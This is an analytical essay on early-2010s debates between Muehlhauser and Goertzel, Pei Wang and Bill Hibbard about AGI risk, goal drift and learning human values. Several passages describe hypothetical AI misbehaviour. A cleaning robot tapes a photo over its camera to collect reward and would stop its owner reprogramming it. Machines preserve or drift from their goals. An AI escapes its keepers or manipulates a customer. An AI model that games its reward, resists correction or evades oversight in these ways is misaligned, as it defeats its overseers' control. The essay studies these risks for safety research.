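Goertzel observed that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but getting someone else's work banned takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He concluded that his intuitions were enough to get OpenCog going and that the institute's were not enough to stop it, though he acknowledged that Muehlhauser had never asked to stop it. This accurately described how most software got written in 2012, but it isn't true of every activity. A company with a new drug has to show that it is reasonably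 safe before selling it, because strangers will be harmed if the company is wrong. Strangers would also be harmed by a mistake with AGI.

### Goertzel's own interviews and his later views

Goertzel also interviewed people in these years, for the online transhumanist magazine *h+*. Goertzel (2013) collected the interviews in *Between Ape and Artilect* and explained his method, which was close to Muehlhauser's. He emailed each person a list of questions, replied to the answers, and edited the messages into one continuous dialogue. He did most of the interviews in late 2010 and early 2011. The book includes a chapter with Anissimov on the risks of artificial superintelligence and one with Muehlhauser on rationality, risk and the future of AGI. The Anissimov interview was out by April 2011, when LessWrong users discussed it in the thread *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*. In it, Anissimov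 asked whether one would rather have an AI based on Hitler or on Gandhi, and challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design a Nanny that worked properly. Goertzel interviewed Omohundro in the same month, and in IEET's *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* Omohundro said that he disliked the phrase "existential risk". Muehlhauser interviewed Goertzel again in October 2013, on a less contentious subject. MIRI, as the institute was by then called, wanted to turn Friendly AI research into an academic field, and in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* Muehlhauser (2013) asked what Goertzel had learned from doing this for AGI.

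Bostrom's 2014 book made the kind of careful case that Goertzel had been asking for, but it did not persuade him. In his 2015 review, Goertzel agreed that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely way to get there, and that the results would be hard to predict. He partly agreed that such a machine would end up with goals that have little to do with human values. He did not agree that this would quite likely end the human race, since machines far more advanced than people might go elsewhere and leave them alone. He found Bostrom more rigorous than the institute but no more convincing, and asked whether the "wide range" in Bostrom's definition meant 90 per cent of goals or 0.01 per cent. In 2010 he had listed Bostrom among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea, but he now thought Bostrom hinted at it throughout the book without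 ever stating that doom was probable.

He also went further than he had in 2012 on competition between AIs. He argued that a machine that insists on keeping its identity and utility function has fewer options when it designs a successor than one that does not care, and so might lose a struggle for power. This is a fair objection to the idea that every powerful AI will protect its goals. It is little comfort to humans, though, because competition that favors machines willing to abandon their values would also favor those willing to abandon kindness.

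By September 2026 the heads of large AI companies were raising the alarm themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called on the leading developers to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, found much of this reasonable. He agreed that the risks were real and that developers were not taking adequate care, and he noted that the warnings now came from practical people who worked on real systems. But he still called the thesis of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "extremely incorrect". He also thought the companies' sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism, and he doubted that the answer was to put the right people in control of AGI. In his theory, people, companies and combinations of people and AI turn harmful when something pushes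 them out of balance, usually a struggle with others over limited resources. In 2012 he had set Omohundro's drives aside because he did not expect AIs to be in that kind of struggle.

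## Muehlhauser and Pei Wang on designing safety or teaching it

Pei Wang, like Goertzel, wanted to raise an AGI much as people raise a child, and the two had edited several books on AGI together. Wang's reasons came from his own theory of intelligence. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he had been working on it since at least 1995, when he finished a doctoral dissertation at Indiana University on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. His exchange with Muehlhauser has only eight messages, most of them about whether an AGI's designers can determine in advance what goals it will have.

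### Too little knowledge, too few resources

Wang told Muehlhauser that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment "under insufficient knowledge and resources". A doctor in a crowded emergency ward works under this condition because her information is incomplete and partly wrong, new patients keep arriving, and she has no time to go through everything she knows before treating the next one. A program that sorts a list of names does not, because it has all the names, follows a method that is sure to succeed, and runs until it has finished. By Wang's definition, the program has no intelligence, however fast it is. Wang (2019) still defended this definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that it explains many features of thinking and gives the field a sound foundation.

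AIXI fails the same test because it assumes unlimited computing power, and Wang said that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems of that type and would have to be rejected along with it. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer (2015) similarly argued that decision theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are unsuitable for AGI because both assume more knowledge and resources than such a system can have.

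Muehlhauser did not want to argue over the word "intelligence". He and Salamon used it to mean an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to "optimize the world according to its preferences", and he said a system of Wang's kind could have this capacity just as an approximation of AIXI could. He also asked whether humans were close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. If they were not, he could not see why Wang thought nobody would ever build the kind of AGI the paper described. Wang did not answer this in the dialogue. He had already objected that a notion broad enough to cover both AIXI and NARS might support only trivial conclusions, since the two have so little in common.

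A machine does not have to meet Wang's definition to be dangerous, so Muehlhauser was right not to base the argument on it. But Muehlhauser's own definition assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same while it acts on the world. Wang rejected that assumption, and in NARS preferences change with what the system learns.

### How NARS gets its goals

Wang referred Muehlhauser to a section on goals in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*. It distinguishes *original goals*, which people give the system, from *derivative goals*, which the system works out itself. Few original goals can be reached in a single action, so if NARS has goal A and believes that achieving B will lead to A to some extent, it derives B as a goal.

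Suppose NARS runs a greenhouse and the owner gives it the goal of healthy tomatoes. It has learned that watering keeps tomatoes healthy and requires water in the tank, so it derives the goal of a full tank. Because pumping might ruin something more important, NARS adjusts the *desire-value* of a full tank before starting the pump. This value measures how desirable a state is in view of all the goals the system has considered. The tomatoes and a goal of being ready for fires might raise the value of a full tank, while the electricity used for pumping might lower it. NARS pursues only states with a high desire-value, and when two of them conflict, it pursues the one with the higher value.

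After deriving a goal, NARS handles it independently of the goal it came from. A complete record of every goal's origin would take more memory and time than the system has, and a full tank may still be useful for other purposes after the tomato season ends. A means can therefore become an end, and can even interfere with the goal it once served. Wang calls this *goal alienation*, an idea he based on what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937. Wang's examples are music and games, which people probably first took up as means to something else and now enjoy for their own sake. He thinks that an AI could avoid alienation by deriving only goals that it can prove consistent with its original ones, but that it would then be like an ordinary computer, which does literally what its users ask.

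Wang's conclusions about safety follow from this account in five steps:

1. An AGI never knows enough to be certain that a means will serve its end.
2. It therefore derives goals from beliefs that may be false, and it cannot keep track of why it has each goal.
3. Two AGIs with the same design and the same original goals can end up with very different goals if they have different experiences.
4. An AGI whose goals remained good could still do harm in an unfamiliar situation, simply because it did not know better.
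5. No designer can therefore guarantee that an AGI will be safe. People can influence its morality mainly by controlling its experience, especially early on, and this is what Wang means by education.

He added that education gives no guarantee either, because nobody can control everything that happens to a machine. He did not think logic or probability theory would change this, because a proof can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but how a machine will behave in the world is an empirical question. He compared the demand for a safe design to requiring parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal.

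This is a strong argument against guarantees but a weaker one for relying on education, because education works only on a pupil with the right design. Children respond to a good upbringing partly because they are born wanting affection and approval. A tiger cub raised with the same care still grows up to behave like a tiger. An AGI's designers would have to build in something that made it respond to its teachers as a child does. Wang granted that original goals matter, but in the dialogue he did not say which ones would make a machine teachable.

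### Four reasons not to slow down

Wang gave four reasons why he thought it was wrong to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research. One was that Muehlhauser and Salamon had the wrong kind of AGI in mind, which led to the dispute over definitions.

Wang also argued that only AI research itself would show which kinds of AGI are possible, and that banning research because of imaginary risks would damage humanity as much as risky research does. Muehlhauser agreed in general but denied that the risks were imaginary. He said that a very broad range of machines with a roughly human capacity to adapt would have convergent instrumental goals, even if they were short of knowledge and resources. He could also have pointed out that he had proposed slowing research down, not banning it.

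Wang claimed that friendliness would come from education. Muehlhauser replied that he could not tell whether they disagreed, since the approach to Friendly AI he found most promising also involved learning. The machine would learn what humans value, then extrapolate to what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Wang wondered where the specifications would come from, since humans agree on almost nothing. Muehlhauser thought philosophers and computer scientists could start on this problem immediately. He had linked to a list of open problems in AI safety and said that most of them could be worked on without knowing how to build an AGI. This was a good answer to Wang's claim that there was no chance of making an AGI safe before knowing how to build one. But someone who worked out exactly what humans want would still have to keep a machine pursuing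 it, which Wang thought impossible.

Wang's last reason was that Yudkowsky's approach to Friendly AI had "several serious conceptual and theoretical problems", and that AGI researchers had ignored it because they had not bothered to criticise it. Muehlhauser conceded the problems. He wrote that Friendly AI might be incoherent and looked impossible at that moment, but might also be the only way to secure a good future. Neither man argued this point well. Wang did not say in that message what the problems were, and his claim that researchers had not bothered to criticise the approach overlooked Goertzel, who had done so at length in 2010. Muehlhauser's reply explains why someone should work on safety, but does not show that Yudkowsky's approach is a better use of money than, for example, studying how early AGIs learn.

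#### The bird flu question

Wang had also written that higher safety "can only be achieved by more research on all related topics". Muehlhauser asked whether he believed this of every subject. He noted that the virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and asked whether scientists should vigorously look for ways to make it even deadlier to humans. He said he was not comparing AGI research to supervirus research in general, and only wanted to understand why Wang rejected his recommendation.

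Wang answered, without discussing the virus, that nobody currently had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow their research for the sake of safety, though Muehlhauser was free to promote his own line of work and attract people to it. This implies that good enough evidence could justify a slowdown, so Wang gave up the general principle. Virologists had such evidence about flu, which had killed people for centuries, but in 2012 nobody had observed an AGI. Their underlying disagreement was about what to do before such evidence exists, and Wang never explained how researchers could get it safely if Muehlhauser was right about the danger.

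### Would an AGI protect its goals?

On 19 April Muehlhauser turned to the central disagreement. He accepted that an AGI would change its instrumental goals as it learned, but argued that it would have a reason to preserve its final ones. He quoted Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them. Muehlhauser added that the more knowledge and resources a machine has, the more confidently one can predict that it will succeed. If a superintelligent machine has the single final goal of playing through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, it will almost certainly do so.

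Wang never replies in the dialogue to the actual argument in Bostrom's paper. He could not get hold of it when Muehlhauser first appealed to it, and his last two messages do not mention it. On 20 April, the day after Muehlhauser quoted the key passage, Wang wrote that they had both made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time. He left the arguments to readers and future publications.

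Wang's theory does suggest one. Muehlhauser had treated the goals that change in Wang's account as instrumental, and Bostrom says his own argument covers only final goals, since any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals. But in NARS, the system can come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. If that happens often enough, the machine's original goals may survive but have little effect on what it does.

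After a year, the greenhouse owner connects the sprinklers to the water mains, so the tank no longer helps the tomatoes. On cold nights the pump takes power from the heater, and the machine has all this information. If it works as Bostrom describes, with healthy tomatoes as its only final goal, it will switch off the pump and heat the greenhouse. If it works as Wang describes, a full tank may have become an end in itself. With a desire-value of 0.8 for the full tank and 0.7 for a warm greenhouse, the machine will run the pump and let the tomatoes freeze.

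The owner could tell the two apart by watching the pump on the first cold night. But a machine of Bostrom's kind would also keep pumping if it had not understood the new pipes, so the owner should ask it beforehand what pumping will do to the tomatoes. If it correctly predicts that they will freeze and then pumps anyway, its goals have drifted.

To learn whether the machine had any reason to stop the drift, the owner would also need to test a new machine that still cared mainly about tomatoes. The owner could tell it what had happened to the old one and offer it a program that uses few resources and regularly checks whether each subgoal still helps the tomatoes. If Bostrom's argument is right, the new machine will accept, because it would probably grow fewer healthy tomatoes without the program. On Wang's account, it might accept or refuse, depending on which of its many goals was strongest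 at the time.

Bostrom and Wang may both be right, because an agent can have a reason to keep its final goals and still fail to keep them. In one of the cases Bostrom listed, an agent would change a final goal because part of its utility function takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth. If storing that part uses resources worth 5 units, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will ever make a difference of 100 units, it is worth only 1 unit and the agent should delete it. Wang's machines are always short of memory and time, so they would face this choice often. However, Bostrom's agent deletes something after working out that it can do without it, whereas NARS loses track of its reasons without ever deciding to.

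Wang's case is weakest for very capable machines. A full history of every derived goal might be too large to keep, but a list of the original goals would be short, and a machine could periodically check its behaviour against it. The check would sometimes go wrong, as Wang would surely say, but it would catch a pump that was freezing the tomatoes. Both accounts are worrying. Bostrom's implies that a machine that starts with bad goals will resist correction. On Wang's account, a machine that starts with good goals may lose them, though a badly brought-up one might still learn better, which is an advantage over Bostrom's.

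### The case for caution in Wang's own argument

One of the first readers to comment on the dialogue accepted the comparison of an AGI to a child but, unlike Wang, concluded that nobody should try to raise an AGI if doing so is at least as uncertain as raising a child. The reader wrote that people are bad at educating children, who "routinely grow up to be awful people", and that an AGI would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most humans fairly predictable. The reader thought Wang had given a good argument against spending more on AI safety but none against spending less on AI capabilities.

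This was a little unfair to Wang, who did argue that capabilities research should continue because people will learn how to educate AGIs by interacting with baby ones. But that is a reason to build a few weak systems and study them for a long time, not to build more powerful ones before anyone has learned how to teach the weak ones.

Other readers defended the comparison. One pointed out that most children grow up to be average people and very few become Genghis Khan, so an AGI would only have to turn out as well as the average person. Someone else asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A third reader argued that an AGI's teachers would have huge advantages over parents, because the teachers could read its thoughts, raise it in a virtual world they controlled, and copy the pupils that turned out well.

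The point about copies is the best of these, since copying one success could replace thousands of uncertain upbringings, but it depends on the teachers being able to recognise a success. Another commenter compared the teachers to monkeys who keep a man in a cave and make him produce better food and toys. The monkeys watch the entrance in case he runs, and do not realise that he is at the back building a machine gun out of spare parts.

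If different groups each raise their own AGI, a method that nearly always works may still not be good enough. Suppose an upbringing succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a hundred laboratories each raise one machine independently. The chance that all of them turn out well is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one would probably go wrong. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, Wang's view that nobody can guarantee safety strengthens the case for slowing down.

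### Wang's later answers

Wang continued to give interviews about AGI. His list, *Interviews*, includes the dialogue with Muehlhauser and an interview titled "On the Path to Artificial General Intelligence" in *h+*, the magazine that published Goertzel's interviews. More recently, he was a guest on a Temple University podcast. According to the episode page, Pang's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang*, he explained that a computer can be intelligent without copying a biological brain, and that people still disagree about whether large language models can lead to AGI. He set out his views on safety more fully in three papers.

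The first, *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang 2012), came out of the AGI conference in Oxford in December 2012. In it, Wang explained his objection to Yudkowsky's approach, which he had not done in the dialogue. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many rounds of changing itself. Wang objected that a system with limited resources cannot know exactly what its actions will lead to, and that its goals will inevitably change with experience. He did not think this was necessarily bad, since human nature grew out of animal nature and diverged from it.

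Wang was more accommodating to Omohundro. He agreed that AGIs were very likely to develop goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, whatever goals people gave them. But he argued that an AGI would also have other goals, so it need not pursue resources at all costs. He thought everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if they became dominant, and that the solution for both humans and AGIs is to prevent that dominance rather than try to stop the goals from forming.

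This brought him closer to Muehlhauser than anything he had said in April, because he now accepted that dangerous goals would probably arise and that someone had to keep them in check. But in his theory, nobody fully controls which goals become dominant. Other people also hold human greed back, since they can refuse to trade with a greedy person or call the police, but this works less well against someone much more powerful than they are.

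A reader on LessWrong was puzzled by the paper's claim that an AGI *should* have goals that may be logically inconsistent, and could not tell whether Wang considered inconsistency desirable or merely unavoidable. Wang's online book suggests that he thought it was both, since he regarded goal alienation as inevitable and as the source of much that people admire in one another.

#### Raising a baby AGI

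Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, turned the comparison with a child into a rough plan. They argued that a new AGI would have no experience and only the resources people gave it, so it could not charm its keepers into releasing it or hide how intelligent it was. Its teachers could watch for rapid self-improvement, attempts to gather resources, and skills related to warfare, and should let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. Even the most dramatic predictions, they wrote, do not have a machine going from harmless to world-threatening in a single step, so there would be time to intervene.

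They also doubted that a realistic AGI would turn on humanity. An all-knowing machine would instantly see that humans might threaten it, but it would also see many other ways of dealing with the threat. A limited machine with many competing goals might never consider whether humans were a threat, or might think of them as valuable partners. It would also know that it could fail and that a more powerful AI might be lying in wait.

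The plan is more careful than Wang's messages in 2012. It cites nuclear energy and biological agents as technologies that people should develop with similar caution, which comes close to answering Muehlhauser's question about the flu. But it relies on the claim that an AI is unlikely to think of using skills it has never been trained in. This fits badly with the plan's own requirement that an AGI must cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Fear of failure would also restrain a machine only while it thought it might lose.

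#### Speed and level

In the dialogue, Wang had left open whether humans are near a ceiling. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) suggested that intelligence, as they defined it, has an upper bound not much higher than the human level. They argued that a system's intelligence is its ability to learn, meaning the rate at which its problem-solving ability, *S*(*t*), increases over time. An ordinary program has a constant *S* and therefore no intelligence. They expected most machine-learning programs to improve more and more slowly towards a limit. In many AGI projects, including Wang's, *S* would rise at a steady rate without limit. An intelligence explosion would require both *S* and its rate of increase to grow exponentially, and they did not think anyone could build such a system.

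Even if they were right about that bound, the danger that worried Muehlhauser would remain, because what a machine can do to people depends on *S*. Suppose a human scores 100, and a machine starts at 10 and gains 5 points a month. The machine will overtake the human after a year and a half and reach 1,000 after sixteen and a half years. People would have much longer to react than in a sudden explosion, but they would still end up living with a machine far more capable than they are.

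The same paper concluded that an AGI's behaviour would be understandable and predictable "in principle", because its builders would have to understand how intelligence works. Three years earlier, in 2015, Wang and his co-authors had written that nobody could predict what an adaptive system would do in the medium to long term in a complex, unknown environment, even with its full source code. The two statements are consistent if "in principle" means that someone who knew everything the machine had experienced could explain its behaviour. The people in charge of a real AGI would not know all of that, so the 2015 statement would apply to them.

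## Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard on learning human values and on who controls AI

Unlike Wang, Bill Hibbard accepted Muehlhauser's picture of a powerful AI as an agent that maximises a utility function. He and Muehlhauser disagreed about how hard it would be to put human values into that function, and about whether to worry more that the AI would have the wrong values or that it would have the values of a few powerful people.

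Hibbard had been criticising the Singularity Institute for almost a decade. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, he published a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in 2003 and another of its "collective volition" theory in 2005. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, also from 2005, he argued that societies had been moving toward equality and that intelligent machines could reverse this, because people would no longer be roughly equal in intelligence.

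In his first message to Muehlhauser, on 11 April 2012, Hibbard argued that "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" was too pessimistic about machines learning human values, since a machine much more intelligent than people should be able to learn what people value. He worried more about an AI that accurately knew the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else for their benefit than about one that exterminated everyone because it could not learn their values.

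### Knowing what people want and wanting it too

Hibbard wrote that people learn each other's values by living close together for a long time, and that AIXI's model of the world would include the people in it and therefore their values. He added that Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, also assumed that a machine could learn human values. On 16 April he made the more general claim that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values.

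Muehlhauser agreed with nearly all of this but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". One reader of his published exchange with Hibbard argued similarly that a hostile AI might learn human values in order to manipulate people. Muehlhauser's reply is sound because Hibbard's claim was about what a machine could learn, and learning human values offers no protection unless someone also builds the machine to pursue them.

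Muehlhauser then said that billions of possible goal systems would lead to human extinction. He compared getting the first superintelligent AI to learn and maximise human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. The comparison is fair in that people who barely manage to build something rarely get the fine details right on the first try. But counting goal systems has the same weakness as Salamon's argument about random minds. Engineers would have a commercial reason to aim for human values, because customers want machines that do what they mean.

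#### The Golem Genie

To show how hard it is to say what people want, Muehlhauser quoted a thought experiment from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a paper he had written with his colleague Louie Helm. In it, an unstoppable genie promises to return in fifty years, when people must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If they have nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone puts into words. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, for example polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. When quoting the passage to Hibbard, Muehlhauser changed "moral principles" to "utility function".

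The genie is dangerous because it is both immensely powerful and completely literal. Muehlhauser and Helm try several moral theories on a machine with these two properties:

- If its goal is to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one perfect experience.
- If its goal is to minimise human suffering, it would probably find a painless way to kill everyone.
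- If its goal is to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people so that all they want is to lie on the ground.

The goal in the last case sounds harmless, but it may be easier for the machine to change people's desires than to satisfy them, because each person's desires are inconsistent and different people's desires conflict.

Hibbard wrote that reasonable people would not want the universe of blissful minds, so an AI with an accurate model of human values would not want it either. He agreed that any written summary of human values would be wrong, but he took this as a reason not to write one. Linguists had spent generations writing rules for language, and programs based on those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned statistically from large amounts of human language did better, and he expected learning to work better for values too.

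This answers the three examples well but doesn't solve the genie problem. "Learn what people value and maximise it" is also an instruction, and someone has to specify it so that a literal machine will carry it out as intended.

#### What the instruction leaves unclear

Hibbard asked Muehlhauser to explain why this seemed so hard. On 1 May Muehlhauser replied that the problem was worse than a lack of programming skill, because nobody knew what the instruction meant. He asked three sets of questions:

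1. Who counts as human? He asked about infants, people with brain injuries, close relatives of modern humans whom scientists might bring back from old DNA, people with heavily enhanced minds, and minds that someone has copied onto a computer.
2. Which values count? They could be whatever the brain's reward system encodes, or what people would want after their values had been extrapolated or made consistent. In the second case, someone has to choose the procedure.
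3. How should the machine combine the preferences of different people?

Hibbard had already raised some of these difficulties on 20 April, when he wrote that people's preferences are often too inconsistent to fit any utility function, that they change with experience, including through propaganda, and that they differ from person to person. He was most troubled that some groups want to subjugate or exterminate others. He thought that removing such wishes might require "semantic surgery" on the values given to the machine, though not on the people who hold them.

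Muehlhauser feared that building a Friendly AI would require solving huge parts of philosophy, which has settled few of its questions in 2,500 years. Hibbard thought there was no perfect solution but a range of adequate ones. Everyday practice supports Hibbard's view to some extent, since hospitals treat patients without a finished theory of who counts as a person. The comparison is limited, though, because Muehlhauser was imagining a machine that nobody could correct, and hospitals can fix their mistakes.

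### The proposition about extinction

Hibbard argued that these problems need not lead to disaster, because people agree about the worst outcome. On 20 April he wrote that every reasonable person assigns the lowest possible value to any future that includes human extinction. On 9 May he added that an AI's utility function would therefore do the same "over a broad range of solutions" to the technical problems. He asked Muehlhauser whether he agreed and, if so, how extinction could still be highly probable.

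Muehlhauser took a month to reply. He restated the proposition as one about "almost any" utility function that came from an attempt to combine human preferences, which was stronger than what Hibbard had written, and made three objections:

- Most people think some fates are worse than death, so extinction would not get the very lowest value.
- Some people think that extinction would be better than the present state of the world, if it came without much suffering. He cited *Better Never to Have Been*, a book by the philosopher David Benatar.
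- Even if a function clearly gave extinction a terrible score, its makers would still have to define "human" exactly, and a powerful, literal machine could do something terrible that fitted their definition. He mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which machines that must guard people from harm deprive them of their liberty.

On 24 June Hibbard conceded some points. He removed the word "broad", saying he had never meant "almost any", and changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" to allow for people who prefer death when they are suffering badly. He thought most such people would want to live if someone cured their disease or ended their poverty, and that a powerful AI with human values would do this for them. He dismissed Benatar's book as an inaccurate expression of human values, because natural selection has made people want to survive and reproduce. He said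 the story was not about extinction, and that its machines followed a nine-word rule the writer had designed to make the plot work.

Muehlhauser accepted the new wording but was puzzled by the reply about Benatar, since some people do hold such views. He asked whether Hibbard counted only evolved drives as human values, or also the conclusions people reach by thinking. Hibbard ended the dialogue on 7 July without answering. The question matters because many people have come to care about strangers and animals partly through argument, and a machine that learned only evolved drives would miss that concern.

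The objection about Benatar does not refute Hibbard's narrower claim. Suppose people rate futures from 0 to 1 and the machine averages their ratings. If 98 per cent rate extinction at 0 and 2 per cent rate it at 1, the average is 0.02, still close to the bottom of the scale.

However, a machine can give extinction a very low score and still risk it. Suppose extinction scores 0.02 and the machine must choose between two plans. The cautious plan leads to a future with an average rating of 0.8. The bold plan has a 90 per cent chance of a future that everyone rates at 1 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The bold plan scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902, so the machine chooses it. To prevent this, the function has to reflect how much worse extinction is than an ordinary future, and neither man discussed that.

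The proposition also covers only machines whose makers have managed to give them some combination of human values. Muehlhauser mainly feared machines with other goals, so extinction could still be likely even if Hibbard was entirely right about the proposition. Hibbard had said that his proposition was only about extinction, and a machine that doesn't cause extinction can do other dreadful things. In his last long message, Muehlhauser imagined AIs that lobotomise people, keep them in zoos, or leave them on the ground attached to drips.

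### Machines that chase the reward

The two men agreed that reinforcement learners pose a technical danger. A *reinforcement learner* receives a number, called a reward, along with its other observations, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Its makers hope it will do so by doing the job they want done. Muehlhauser told Hibbard that nobody could build a Friendly AI this way. This made Hibbard curious, because Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper had treated AIXI, a reinforcement learner, as an important milestone. Muehlhauser answered that reinforcement learning was an important advance, but such agents could not take on human-friendly goals.

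Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had shown what can go wrong by imagining an agent with a "delusion box", meaning any device that lets it change its own inputs. For example, a cleaning robot might get a reward each minute equal to the share of the floor that looks clean to its camera. Because people keep walking in with muddy shoes, cleaning earns 0.8 on average. A photograph of a spotless floor, taped over the lens, would earn 1. If the robot is sure the photograph will work, it will tape it up and stop cleaning.

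The robot does not even have to be sure that the photograph works. If the probability that it works is *p*, using it is worth at least *p*, while cleaning is worth at most 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*), because no reward can be higher than 1. The photograph is therefore the better choice once *p* is more than 1/(2 − 0.8), or about 83 per cent, and the robot can reach that confidence by exploring. Ring and Orseau also argued that, under certain conditions, an ideal reinforcement learner with a delusion box would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Such a robot would have a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it.

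#### Value learners

In the dialogue, Muehlhauser quoted a remedy by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who proposed *value learners* in *Learning What to Value* (2011). A value learner does not know its utility function at first. It considers many possible functions and updates their probabilities as it gathers evidence about which one is right.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a short explanation of Dewey's idea, uses the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 70 per cent probability to the customer wanting the sandwich at work, and a correct delivery has a utility of 1. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected utility of 0.7. If checking the customer's calendar would settle the question but reduce utility by 0.1, checking first has an expected utility of 0.9, so the drone will check.

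The designers still have to tell a value learner what counts as evidence, which is much of the difficulty. The drone judges each possible future by what it would believe in that future about the customer's wishes. If it counts what the customer says as evidence, it might score well by persuading the customer to accept whichever address is nearer.

#### Model-based utility functions

Hibbard proposed his remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), which was still under review when the dialogue began. The paper splits the calculation of utility into two steps. The agent first uses its observations and actions to build a model of the world, and then scores the state of the world in that model. Hibbard took the idea from how his own mind works. His dogs were out of sight while he was writing, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy, and he cared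 about the dogs rather than what he happened to see.

With this design, the cleaning robot scores how clean the floor is in its model. The model includes the photograph, so the robot predicts that dirt will build up where the camera can no longer see it. The robot gains nothing by covering the lens and becomes worse at finding dirt.

Hibbard demonstrated this with two toy agents. One has to match the position of a switch that may change at random on every fourth step. If the agent watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. It could instead feed itself false observations, but then it could only guess and its average would fall to 0.5, so it keeps watching the switch. Hibbard (2013) put the same reasoning more plainly in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He wrote that he did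 not become a methamphetamine addict because he valued his health and his wife and could foresee that he would stop valuing them.

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove that every such agent will behave well, and that in a perfectly predictable world an agent that had learned the rules would have no reason to keep watching. The designers also have to describe what they want in terms that match something in the model the agent later learns. Hibbard's example was a function that gives 1 when "John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise. A machine with this function would not fool itself about John Smith's condition, but it might keep him sedated in a sterile room for the rest of his life. Hibbard had a good solution to self-deception, but it did not answer Muehlhauser's question about what to value.

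The paper also includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to change its utility function. This result supports Muehlhauser's view in his debate with Wang.

### A design that answers the three questions

Later in 2012, Hibbard tried to deal directly with the difficulties Muehlhauser had raised. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he began with the problem that a machine must be powerful to learn human values, but a powerful machine is not safe until it has learned them. He proposed separating learning from acting. One agent would only watch and build a model of the world, including every person's values, while many safe AIs of human-level ability talked to people on its behalf. A different agent would then use the model to act.

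The design has an answer to each of Muehlhauser's questions. The designers list the people whose values count. The machine's model of each person explores a simulation of a possible future and rates it from 0 to 1, and these ratings serve as the people's values. The machine then applies a curve that gives extra weight to improvements for people who are badly off, and averages the results. With a square-root curve, raising one person's rating from 0.04 to 0.09 would add 0.1 to that person's part of the total, while raising another's from 0.64 to 0.69 would add only about 0.03.

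Hibbard also noticed that such a machine might change people to make them easier to please, as in Muehlhauser and Helm's story about lying on the ground. He therefore used the models of people as they are now to judge the future, so the machine would gain nothing by changing what people later want.

This improved on what he had said in the dialogue, and the Singularity Institute gave the paper its Turing Prize that December, as Hobson (2012) reported in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*. But the design needs safe human-level AIs before it can start, so it assumes that someone has already solved a smaller version of the problem. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, found the design very similar to the ideas of the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He also admitted that his curve was "a hack", because nobody seemed to have a good theory of how to combine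 people's values.

Today's language models support Hibbard's view on learning and Muehlhauser's on motivation. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, much as Hibbard expected from the example of translation, and they can explain why people would hate a universe of tiny blissful minds. Yet companies still train them separately to behave well, which would be unnecessary if understanding values were enough. The learning problem is also not fully solved. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that common methods infer people's values from their behaviour by assuming that people act effectively to get what they want. It proposes that machines also infer values from other values, as one might guess that a mother who cares about her child's asthma also cares about clean air. But a machine that made such inferences perfectly could still use them to sell her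 things she does not need.

### Whom the machine would serve

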